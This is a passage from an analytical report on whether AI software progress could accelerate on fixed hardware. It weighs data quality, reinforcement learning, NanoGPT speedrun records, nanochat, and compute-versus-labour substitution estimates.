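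By the same logic, adding text on a neglected subject could steepen the curve for that subject. But experiments that filter out a subject tell us little about the effect of improving a general collection. Ordinary filters mostly remove spam, repetition and badly extracted pages, and the larger models in Mohri's experiments performed well despite such text. Better data could have a negative γ for general web text and a positive one for specialised skills. No one has measured which effect is larger at the frontier.

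### Why the source of the gains matters when hardware is fixed

Data progress seems well suited to a period of fixed hardware, because a developer can replace one collection of text with a better one and run the same training job on the same machines. Researchers can also do much of the search for better data with little compute. Li and colleagues' smallest standard run takes about 26 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, compared with 3,700 hours for the 7-billion-parameter run whose scores it helps predict. Automated researchers could train many small models on different mixtures of text and keep those that work.

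However, most of the datasets in the 2026 experiment were selected from the same Common Crawl archive. Better selection brings a run closer to the best result possible with existing text, and each improvement leaves less room for the next. The best text is already scarce. Li and colleagues' dataset contains 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1% of the archive. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion tokens, and a run of that size takes roughly 10^26 FLOP. Repeating text in training helps less after about four passes.

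If data gains ran out completely while model recipes kept improving at the rate measured in the 2026 experiment, progress would fall from 1.57-fold to 1.24-fold a year, roughly halving the number of doublings. An r of 1.2, the median in Forethought's simulation, would fall to below 0.6. This case is extreme, because developers can write or generate new text, but it shows how much the forecast depends on a source of progress that the standard equation leaves out.

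Spending on data also affects the research input used to estimate r, because a count of publishing researchers leaves out that spending. If laboratories bought rapidly growing amounts of expert-written examples, some of the progress credited to researchers came from those purchases, and the estimate of r is too high.

### Would a shortage of data stop an explosion?

The most detailed answer comes from Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which concludes that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. It distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

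| Shortage | Example | Expected effect during the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Too little text of a kind that developers already have | Not significant |
| Quality | No examples better than the best human work | Slower progress once data passes the human level |
| Coverage | No examples of newly invented methods | Slower progress early on |

Forethought dismisses concerns about data quantity because its forecasts extrapolate gains in training efficiency, which don't rely on a growing supply of data. Past gains may have depended on running ever more experiments, which takes more compute, but researchers can reuse the same data in each one.

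Data quality is a harder problem. Laboratories have so far improved their data by extracting what people already know, for example by filtering the web or paying former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once AI systems outperform the best experts, they will have to construct better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one, which uses compute that is also needed for experiments. Forethought expects this to be possible because writing a difficult problem and checking an answer are usually easier than solving it. Reinforcement learning on such problems already teaches some skills beyond the human level.

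Forethought calls the coverage problem a "paradigm tax". Today's models know a lot about Transformers because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about them. A method an AI system has just invented has no such literature. The AI could write up its discovery, but current models learn poorly from a handful of documents, so it would have to generate many varied examples. Models also often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. AI systems might therefore match human researchers on inherited methods but fall behind them on methods the AI systems invent, until better learning techniques remove the problem.

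Forethought argues that neither difficulty would stop the acceleration, because each makes every later step harder by about the same proportion. If each step would have taken less time than the one before, that remains true even if every step takes 50% longer. Forethought would be surprised if these difficulties made the explosion take more than twice as long.

In the research equation, this argument lowers θ but leaves λ and β, and therefore r, unchanged. That holds only if the handicap is constant. If each gain in data quality above the human level is harder to achieve than the last, by more than the historical record implies, then β rises and r falls. The record contains almost no data above the human level, so we can't tell from it whether this will happen. If most measured progress came from data, the claim that the explosion doesn't rely on more data is also somewhat weaker, because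 the same forecasts assume that data quality keeps rising. Forethought accepts that forecasts, including its own, would be too aggressive if better data became much harder to produce.

It does offer one piece of evidence that the effect is small. In many areas, developers have moved from ordinary web text to expert-written examples, and progress may not have slowed. But they also spent much more on data during that time, so steady progress wouldn't show that later improvements were as easy to get as earlier ones.

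After the explosion, AI systems would still have to learn thousands of ordinary jobs. Forethought argues that learning algorithms carry over to new fields much better than trained models do. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, but a network trained on one game can't play the other. If AI learned as efficiently as people, a thousand workers recording their screens and surroundings for four months would provide about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, and Forethought considers this a larger uncertainty than the learning itself.

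### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Much of the recent progress came from training done after pretraining. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. Developers combine this with written reasoning, so the model learns to work through a problem before answering. Forethought thinks this combination was probably the largest single leap in AI performance in the last few years. Ho and Berg estimate a 10-fold gain for early reasoning models, but they don't estimate how that gain varies with compute.

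Gains from reinforcement learning plausibly depend on scale, because a model that never solves a problem gets no signal to learn from. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries and makes 16 attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds once in ten tries, the chance is 81%. A better-pretrained model therefore learns from many problems where a weaker model learns almost nothing. Forethought also cites research in which small models levelled off far below larger models trained for longer, and in which training without enough scale did not produce enough variety in behaviour.

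Forethought thinks strong scale dependence is rather likely here but calls the evidence inconclusive. In August 2026 it knew of no work that gave a clean function from compute to gain, like the curves for pretraining loss. One obstacle is that reinforcement learning probably matters most for the abilities it gives a model on unfamiliar tasks, and researchers have no agreed way to measure those. Another is that reinforcement learning comes last, after developers have chosen the text, pretrained the model and often trained it further on selected material, and changing any of these steps could change the result.

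A full description would also need at least two amounts of compute, one for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning. The gain from reinforcement learning might grow with pretraining compute, because a stronger model finds more solutions, but flatten as reinforcement learning continues on the same model and problems. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning.

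Epoch AI observed that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year although training compute had grown little. It thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. This gives some support to forecasts that assume fixed hardware, but the companies behind those models were still buying more computers for experiments.

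## What happened where hardware was held fixed, or nearly so?

A clean test of the forecasts' assumption would be a field that worked for years on the same stock of computers, and there doesn't seem to be one. The closest cases keep part of the hardware constant while the rest grows:

| Case | What stayed the same | What could still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs from different years | Computer and thinking time | Computers for testing new versions |
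| NanoGPT speedrun | Machine, loss target and training text | Contributors, and the hardware they experiment on |
| nanochat and GPT-2 | Test score to reach | Everything else |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | Training compute | Experiment compute, data spending and staff |

### Chess programs on equal machines

Chess has a single scale of strength, the Elo rating, and anyone can run an old program and a new one on the same computer. Fritz won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995. By one rough comparison, Stockfish 8, a much later engine without a neural network, could have won with about a fiftieth of the compute Fritz used. That is a gain of about 22% a year over two decades. Hardware improved far more, since matching Fritz's 1995 performance by running Fritz itself on modern computers would be well over a thousand times cheaper.

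The answer reverses if the target is the playing strength of 2015. Fritz couldn't reach that level on any plausible computer, so software appears to account for almost all of the improvement.

The same Elo lead can correspond to very different compute-equivalent gains, meaning how many times more compute the old program needs to match the new one. This is because each doubling of compute adds less Elo as a fixed program gets stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that a new engine is always 300 points stronger than an old one at equal compute. Where doubling the old engine's compute adds 50 points, it needs six doublings to catch up, or 64 times the compute. Where a doubling adds only 10 points, it needs 30 doublings, or about a billion times the compute.

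A takeoff forecast depends on something like how much a 1995 team would have gained from 20 years of better software on the same computers. The team could have matched Fritz for a fiftieth of the cost, or spent as much as Fritz's developers and built a much stronger program. Davidson disagrees with Kokotajlo and Lifland about whether to measure the first kind of gain ("down") or the second ("up"). But nobody wrote Stockfish on 1995 computers. Its developers test their changes on modern machines, and some early computers don't have enough memory to load it.

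Epoch AI's estimate of r for Stockfish, 0.83, uses the number of tests run as the research input, so it allows a rough calculation for fixed hardware. If the project ran a constant number of tests each year and λ were 1, efficiency would rise roughly in proportion to the total number of tests so far raised to the power 0.83. It would improve 1.8-fold between the tenth and twentieth years, and another 1.8-fold by the fortieth.

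Epoch also gives figures of 0.25 to 0.32 for research in the US economy as a whole, so software research does seem unusually productive. But only one of Epoch's five software estimates counts experiments, and it is the only one below 1.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on one machine with eight H100 chips. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) require a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and let contestants change almost anything except the stream of training text. The target matches the loss of a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, which Andrej Karpathy and his collaborators trained in the equivalent of 45 minutes on such a machine.

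| Date | Record | Change that set it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's version |
| October 2024 | 24 min 54 s | Muon, a new optimizer |
| October 2024 | 15 min 12 s | Newer activation function, normalization and starting values |
| November 2024 | 5 min 2 s | FlexAttention, a software tool for faster attention |
| January 2025 | 3 min | Several changes to attention and the optimizer |
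| Autumn 2025 | 2 min 20 s | Series of changes to attention, batches and low-level code |
| March 2026 | 1 min 26 s | Many small changes, increasingly to the optimizer and low-level code |
| May 2026 | 1 min 21 s | Adjustable correction to the output of attention |
| June 2026 | 1 min 17 s | Changes by an AI system |

The time fell 15-fold in the first eight months and only about 2-fold in the next fourteen. Records up to the 19th, in January 2025, cut the time by about 14% on average. Later records, up to the 78th in March 2026, cut it by an average of 1.3%.

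Much of the early speedup came from catching up with existing techniques. In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where the idea came from. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas they adapted from elsewhere made it another 3 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest another 1.6 times. One record came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks. Large early gains seem to be normal when people start from an ordinary baseline. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes another contest, in which contributors cut the training time of a model for tabular data from 74 minutes to 0.92 on a single chip.

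It is less clear that progress is still slowing. The record stood near three minutes for half a year until July 2025, and some observers thought participants had run out of ideas. The record then fell by more than 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) credits this to sixteen changes, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds. One contributor, who doesn't work in AI, made most of them outside working hours.

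In July, METR (2026) reported that the average proportional gain per record had stayed steady since January 2025, and estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of labour. In the research equation, constant effort per 1% would mean β is near zero and r is far above 1. But the estimate comes from interviews with two prolific contributors and the judgement of a language model. It also counts only people's time, whereas experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs when METR set AI agents to work on the same problem.

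*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen approaches, most of which made training slower or less accurate, before one shortened the record by 0.6 seconds. At METR's rate, a gain of that size should take one person about 11 hours, so the students' experience suggests that improvements take more labor than that rate implies. The blog calls the existing recipe "a tight local optimum" in nearly every direction they tried.

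Progress in the contest also speeds up later research in a way that progress at the frontier usually doesn't, because each test is a complete training run to the target. Ten runs took seven and a half hours in May 2024 and take less than fifteen minutes now, excluding set-up. Frontier developers tend to use such gains to train larger models, so their tests don't get faster in the same way. Yet the contestants' improvements are smaller than they were in 2024, even though their tests are more than thirty times faster.

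Some of the most recent progress comes from AI. Wang (2026) reported that a system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June. METR's agents, starting from the 78th record, also found real improvements when they used the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents were cheaper than people only for the first few thousand dollars of spending, and METR judged the gains modest compared with what people had invested in the contest.

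### Do the speedrun's gains transfer to larger runs?

In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Gundlach used the speedrun to estimate a yearly rate of software progress. Nearly all of the time saved came from using fewer FLOP, and running the chips more efficiently gave only about a 1.1-fold gain. If Karpathy's version is treated as typical of 2019, the FLOP needed to reach the target fell 1.61-fold a year up to 2026. Measured in doublings per year, that is 43% of the usual 3-fold rate.

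Gundlach's own experiments had implied a gain of 1.58-fold a year for runs of about 10^18 FLOP. This is close to the speedrun rate, but partly by luck, because the 1.58 covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to Transformers. For 2019 to 2023 alone, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77-fold. So improvements to Transformers at a small, fixed scale were probably larger than the experiments suggested. Gundlach thinks the experiments missed some innovations, but also suspects that speedrun contestants have tuned their methods too closely to this one task.

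Some of the gains transfer to larger models. Muon, which reduced the text needed in the speedrun by about a third, has since helped train very large models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Jordan's group also applied the October 2024 recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched GPT-2's largest version on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's recipe. The October recipe had made the small model about 3.5 times faster to train, and it made this model, which is twelve times larger, about 2.5 times cheaper to train, so most of the gain carried over. Gundlach compared training curves and also found similar gains at the two sizes, though slightly larger ones in the small model.

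Other gains probably don't transfer. Jordan expects methods that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on how confident its predictions can be, to fail in larger models. Lowering that cap was enough to set a record in January 2025. Gundlach describes some improvements as scale-specific, meaning they work at one size because someone tuned them for that size.

The contest is also badly suited to finding methods whose advantage grows with scale. The Yale students tried four newer optimizers that build up long-term averages during training. All four failed, which the students attributed to the short run, because the averages need more than 1,500 steps to become useful and a whole speedrun takes about 1,450. The same optimizers might still help a developer who trains for hundreds of thousands of steps. The speedrun is therefore good evidence that software can keep improving on small,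 fixed budgets, but weak evidence that improvements in general don't depend on scale.

### nanochat and GPT-2

Karpathy's later project, nanochat, combines many of the speedrun's methods with better data. In January 2026 it beat the original GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. Training took about three hours on one eight-chip machine and cost about $73. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), put the cost of training the original GPT-2 at about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

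Here only the score stayed fixed, so the 600 includes cheaper hardware. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a possible split:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8× |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Tuning the code to the machine | 2.5× |

Byrnes chose these factors so that they multiply to 600. He says he has no experience training language models and didn't check the split in detail. The data factor reflects the move from GPT-2's Reddit-linked pages to FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational value.

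Counting operations gives a partial check on Byrnes's split. Karpathy thinks the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, processed about 100 billion tokens, which implies roughly 9 × 10^20 FLOP. A nanochat run takes 4.3 × 10^19, according to the project's documentation on Mintlify. Better algorithms and data together cut the compute about 21-fold, compared with 40-fold in Byrnes's split. Gundlach estimates that the price of a FLOP fell 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. Together these account for a factor of about 230 in the fall in cost, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for better use of the chips, the same as Byrnes's figure for tuning.

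The agreement on that last factor is weak evidence, because OpenAI never said how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, and Gundlach warns that the compute could be three times higher or lower. Either split still gives a much slower rate of software progress than the headline figure. A 21-fold reduction over seven years is 1.5-fold a year, and a 40-fold reduction is 1.7-fold. Both rates measure how much less compute it now takes to match a 2019 ability, so they don't measure how much better a model one could train on OpenAI's original budget.

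### Large models trained with the same compute

The best comparison is between GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the two used the same amount of training compute, and the newer one scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI converted the difference into a compute-equivalent gain by looking at how MMLU scores had risen with pretraining compute in the GPT series. It estimated a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, or between 32-fold and about 3,100-fold over five years.

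The gain from GPT-3 to gpt-oss-20b is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of scale dependence, in which nearly all software progress comes from using a few old inventions in ever larger runs. Both models are Transformers with about the same compute budget, and the two post-Transformer inventions that mattered most in earlier experiments explain only part of the gain. The first is the Chinchilla recipe. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and by Hoffmann's scaling law the recipe would have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute. The second is mixture-of-experts, which gpt-oss-20b uses and which might add a factor of 2 to 7. Together these give a 6-fold to 21-fold gain, which is below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Better data and post-training would have to supply most of the rest.

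The gain is probably smaller than it looks, though. MMLU came out in 2020, and its questions have had years to leak into training text. gpt-oss-20b also reasons before answering, unlike the models Epoch AI used for its trend. The model may have been distilled from larger OpenAI models, whose compute the comparison leaves out.

GPT-5 is a second example at the frontier. It is more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about five months earlier, even though Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute. But OpenAI also changed the data and the amount of reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better methods.

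### The parts that kept growing

None of these cases shows what would happen if the researchers' own resources had stopped growing. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b had equal training budgets, but OpenAI had far more staff, experiment compute and money for data when it built the newer model.

Even the speedrun was affected by this growth. Jordan listed nine contributors in February 2025, and METR counted 36 by March 2026, so the second year's slower gains came from a larger group. The contestants also borrowed methods from laboratories with far more hardware. The cap on the model's confidence and the pattern of short and long attention windows came from Google's Gemma 2, and a later method for storing word pairs drew on work by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

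Counting only ideas that METR classed as invented in the contest gives a rough lower figure of a 1.6-fold speedup in training over 22 months, or about 1.3-fold a year. A closed group might do better, because contestants who couldn't copy ideas would have spent more time looking for their own. But the contestants had the latest software tools, and their tests took less compute as the record fell. A frontier laboratory with a fixed stock of machines would have many more researchers, and its experiments would take far more compute than 80 seconds on eight chips.

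## Can researchers keep finding improvements without more hardware?

AI researchers mostly test ideas by training models, so research takes computing power as well as labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, meaning training that didn't produce a public model. The paper also cites estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories two- to threefold. Software improved while researchers were getting more computing power every year, but most estimates of r count only the researchers.

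### Experiment compute in the research equation

Let K be experiment compute and L cognitive labour, the thinking that people or AI systems do. A simple way to combine them into research effort is

R = K^α × L^(1−α)

Here α measures how much compute matters for research. If experiment compute increases by 1%, research effort rises by α percent. This α is unrelated to the scaling exponent of the same name.

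Once AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of machines, L grows in proportion to software efficiency A, but K stays where it is. Effort then grows only as A^(1−α), and progress accelerates only if

(1 − α) × r > 1

If α is 2/3, r has to be above 3, because the fixed compute cuts the effective returns to a third.

Economists often estimate α from spending. A company that minimises its costs spends more on inputs that contribute more, so under standard assumptions α equals compute's share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went to researchers' pay, which is consistent with an α near 2/3. This method assumes that companies judged the value of compute correctly.

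Counting compute also lowers r itself, because the growth in machines explains part of the past progress. Two rough accountings show both effects:

| | OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022 | Informal guesses for leading laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress a year | 3× | 3.5× |
| Growth in labour a year | 2.3× | 1.6× |
| Growth in compute a year | 3.7× | 4× |
| α | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| r if labour gets all the credit | 1.3 | 2.7 |
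| r counting both inputs | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| Returns with compute fixed | 0.32 | 0.90 |

The 1.6-fold growth in labour starts from a doubling of the workforce each year, adjusted for skill, and subtracts an allowance for duplicated work. The α of 0.4 comes from a guess that researchers would progress 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If they would progress three times more slowly, the last figure in that column falls to 0.72.

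Both calculations end below 1, but they measure software progress by training efficiency. Forethought's simulation assumes that each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of AI labour. That would raise the last row to 0.64 and 1.8, so progress would still slow in one case but accelerate in the other. The result depends on α, which nobody has measured well.

In deriving r, Forethought cut it from 4 to 3 to account for experiment compute no longer growing. The size of that cut was a judgement. The formula would cut r to 2.4 if α is 0.4, or to 1.3 if α is 2/3. After the remaining steps of the derivation, the final r would be about 0.85 or 0.25, respectively, instead of 1.2.

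Newer models differ in how they treat experiments. Cunningham and colleagues count them as an input. They assume that software efficiency, staff and experiment compute have all grown about threefold a year, which gives a return to research of about 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports a similar figure, 1.07, for the returns to making AI researchers cheaper to run, and finds a software intelligence explosion in 49% of simulations. But its model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, and Tadepalli leaves limits from experiments to future work. The central estimate is so close to the threshold of 1 that even an α of 0.07 would push it below.

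### How far can labour replace compute?

The formula above assumes that extra labour always helps by the same percentage, however little compute each researcher has. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a cost-minimising company raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, a shortage of one eventually makes more of the other almost useless.

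Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive software progress in each case:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion on fixed hardware |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − α) × r > 1 |
| Below 1 | Improvements get easier to find as software improves |

If improvements got easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

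An elasticity below 1 sets a maximum speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works this out with the standard formula

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of software progress and all three quantities equal 1 today. The parameter ρ is another way of writing the elasticity, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so complements have a negative ρ. As labour grows without limit, the L term shrinks to nothing and the pace levels off. With an α of 1/2 and a ρ of −0.2, it can't rise above 2^5, or about 30 times today's pace, however many AI researchers join and however clever they are.

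Forethought uses an α of 1/2 throughout and treats it as the less important parameter. The maximum is quite sensitive to it, though:

| ρ | σ | Maximum speed-up if α = 1/2 | Maximum speed-up if α = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2× | 1.5× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6× | 2.8× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32× | 7.6× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024× | 58× |

In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI argues that compute and labour are probably strong complements. Nobody has a good estimate of how easily one can replace the other in AI research, so Epoch AI looks at the rest of the economy, where complementary inputs are common. One study of American manufacturing estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI thinks a similar value for AI research would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

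Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that factory data apply to AI research. In those studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms gradually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers who think quickly might make that adjustment in days or weeks.

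Forethought also considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, because abundant labour could improve every part of the research process. It settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and concludes that compute probably wouldn't block an explosion in its early stages. It estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

The conclusion about the early stages holds better for speed than for acceleration. Suppose labour rises 900-fold, as it does at the start of Forethought's simulation, and α is 1/2. Progress becomes 30 times faster if ρ is 0 and 10 times faster if ρ is −0.2. But with ρ at −0.2, a further 1% increase in labour raises effort by only 0.2%, so progress keeps accelerating only if r is above about 5, and otherwise starts to slow from this faster pace.

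### What the laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity σ from how AI companies responded to prices. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. The size of that response gives σ.

In the baseline model, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour would easily replace compute, and an explosion would need only r > 1.

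Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so the compute input is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier run. Frontier-sized experiments have become more expensive as runs have grown, so the same spending now looks like a response to a rising price. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers need compute in fixed proportion to labour, so extra labour alone would achieve nothing.

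The two estimates imply opposite answers, and the data aren't enough to tell which model is right. The weakest figure is research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The newer estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments implies a research-to-training ratio of nine to one, although the two sources may define research and training differently.

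An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption that it did matters most in the second model, where it implies that every company could always run the same number of frontier experiments, so all the variation in experiments per employee comes from the number of employees. The companies may also have bought compute for reasons unrelated to research productivity, such as selling better products.

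The baseline figure is fragile too. If better algorithms make research compute go further, its effective price fell faster than the baseline model assumes. Allowing for efficiency that doubles every eight months lowers σ to about 0.89 (standard error 0.10), which is still statistically compatible with a value of 1. A σ of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which is inside the range Forethought considers likely. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

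More recent compute use suggests that companies see growing value in AI labour. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't publish the share, so it may have started very small. On fixed hardware, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments.

### How much compute past inventions took

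Another approach is to estimate how much compute earlier improvements took to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The original Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Those for byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens, used about 9 × 10^18 FLOP.

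Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no FLOP to develop, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and researchers can check them without a full training run. Some still needed a large cluster for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations would still have been possible under a limit on compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at the capacity of eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of them. Barnett concluded that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and added that researchers under a cap would have used their compute more carefully.

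This is some of the best evidence that discovery doesn't need very large computers, but it counts innovations without weighting them by size, so a 5% improvement counts as much as the Transformer. It also leaves out failed experiments, the earlier work that each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. Those later tests could take a lot of compute. Researchers had to find out whether the Transformer kept its advantage in runs thousands of times larger, and the original paper's 4 × 10^19 FLOP doesn't include that work.

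The compute used for innovations that needed training runs grew 2.5-fold a year. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers weren't just taking advantage of lower prices. Innovations may have come to require more compute to find, or researchers may simply have used the larger machines they had. In the first case, fixed hardware would soon seriously limit progress. If the 2.5-fold trend continued to 2028, the typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP.

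People who work at the laboratories tend to describe compute as the main constraint. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that laboratories have enough researchers but too little compute for experiments. An online discussion, *How do top AI labs vet architecture algorithm changes*, quotes an interview in which Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google's Gemini models, expects more compute to "directly convert into progress". The interviewer put his estimate at an elasticity of 0.5, which falls between the α values of 0.4 and 0.67 in the two accountings. These impressions come from researchers working with scarce compute and human colleagues, and they don't show how a laboratory with a million AI researchers would use the same machines.

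Researchers also have trouble knowing which results from small experiments to trust. Many published methods helped small models but gave no benefit, or did harm, in larger ones. Others help little until models are larger. Josephson explains that when Google researchers introduced multi-query attention in 2019, tests on small models showed little benefit because memory wasn't a problem at that size. The method later became important in large models. Interviews with AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* left it uncertain whether many small experiments could replace large ones.

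### Can software make experiments cheaper?

The most important reply to the compute objection is that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same machines. If training becomes twice as efficient, a lab can train twice as many models of a given ability. Both research inputs then grow in proportion to A, so research effort does too, whatever the values of α and σ. The condition for acceleration is then r > 1 again.

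Better software can make up for a lack of new hardware by letting researchers run more experiments, as long as an experiment on a model of fixed ability stays equally useful. If researchers instead need experiments near the size of the largest run, better software doesn't help, because developers also use it to improve the largest run. A laboratory with enough compute for ten runs, each a tenth the size of its largest training run, still has enough for only ten when its algorithms improve.

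The truth could be in between. Suppose the useful number of experiments grows as A^s, where s is 1 in the optimistic case and 0 in the pessimistic one. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the condition becomes (1 − α + α × s) × r > 1. If α is 2/3 and s is 1/2, r has to be above 1.5, compared with 1 in the optimistic case and 3 in the pessimistic one. Most of the debate about compute bottlenecks is therefore about the value of s.

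Forethought argues from history that s can't be close to zero. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it doesn't seem to have. Barnett's figures also support this, since the compute used to develop new innovations grew 2.5-fold a year while the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold.

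But the growth of training runs could have hidden a slowdown in progress at a fixed scale. Josephson raises a different objection: "small" experiments have become much bigger. A laboratory that tests an idea on a few hundred H100s is using a small fraction of the compute in a frontier run, but far more than researchers had a few years ago. Experiments of that size may be large enough to show which methods gain from scale. If so, progress depended on the absolute size of the experiments, which would stop growing if the hardware did.

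### Can small runs predict large ones?

Whether s is high depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, which Whitfill and Wu include in their second model. If a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run is just as informative, a laboratory can do a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. But this fixed gain speeds up research only once and doesn't change whether progress accelerates. To change that, researchers would have to keep learning to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs.

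A reader who replied to Josephson pointed out that researchers found the Transformer, mixture-of-experts networks and multi-query attention in experiments of around 10^19 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below current frontier runs. Barnett gives a similar figure for the Transformer. The reader argued that an improvement doesn't have to work equally well at small scale, as long as researchers can predict from careful small experiments that it will work at large scale.

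Small experiments have a mixed record of predicting what works at larger scale. They would have favoured the Transformer over the LSTM, though researchers might have badly misjudged how large its advantage would become. The Ant Group team's scaling law for mixture-of-experts networks also held in a test well beyond the data it was fitted to. But an earlier study, which kept the amount of training text fixed, predicted that the advantage of those networks would disappear in large models. A test at about 10^19 FLOP would also have shown no reason to switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling.

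Extrapolation seems to work when researchers test several sizes, change the right variables together and don't go too far beyond their data. This is easier for a laboratory with fixed hardware, because it only needs to predict what works at the size of its largest run, which it has already reached. Its old large runs therefore remain useful evidence, although it can't learn much about methods that only help on hardware it doesn't have.

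### Do better researchers need fewer experiments?

Good researchers learn more from the same compute, which is why research taste matters so much in the AI Futures Project's model. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times. Factory studies of labour and capital don't measure this kind of gain.

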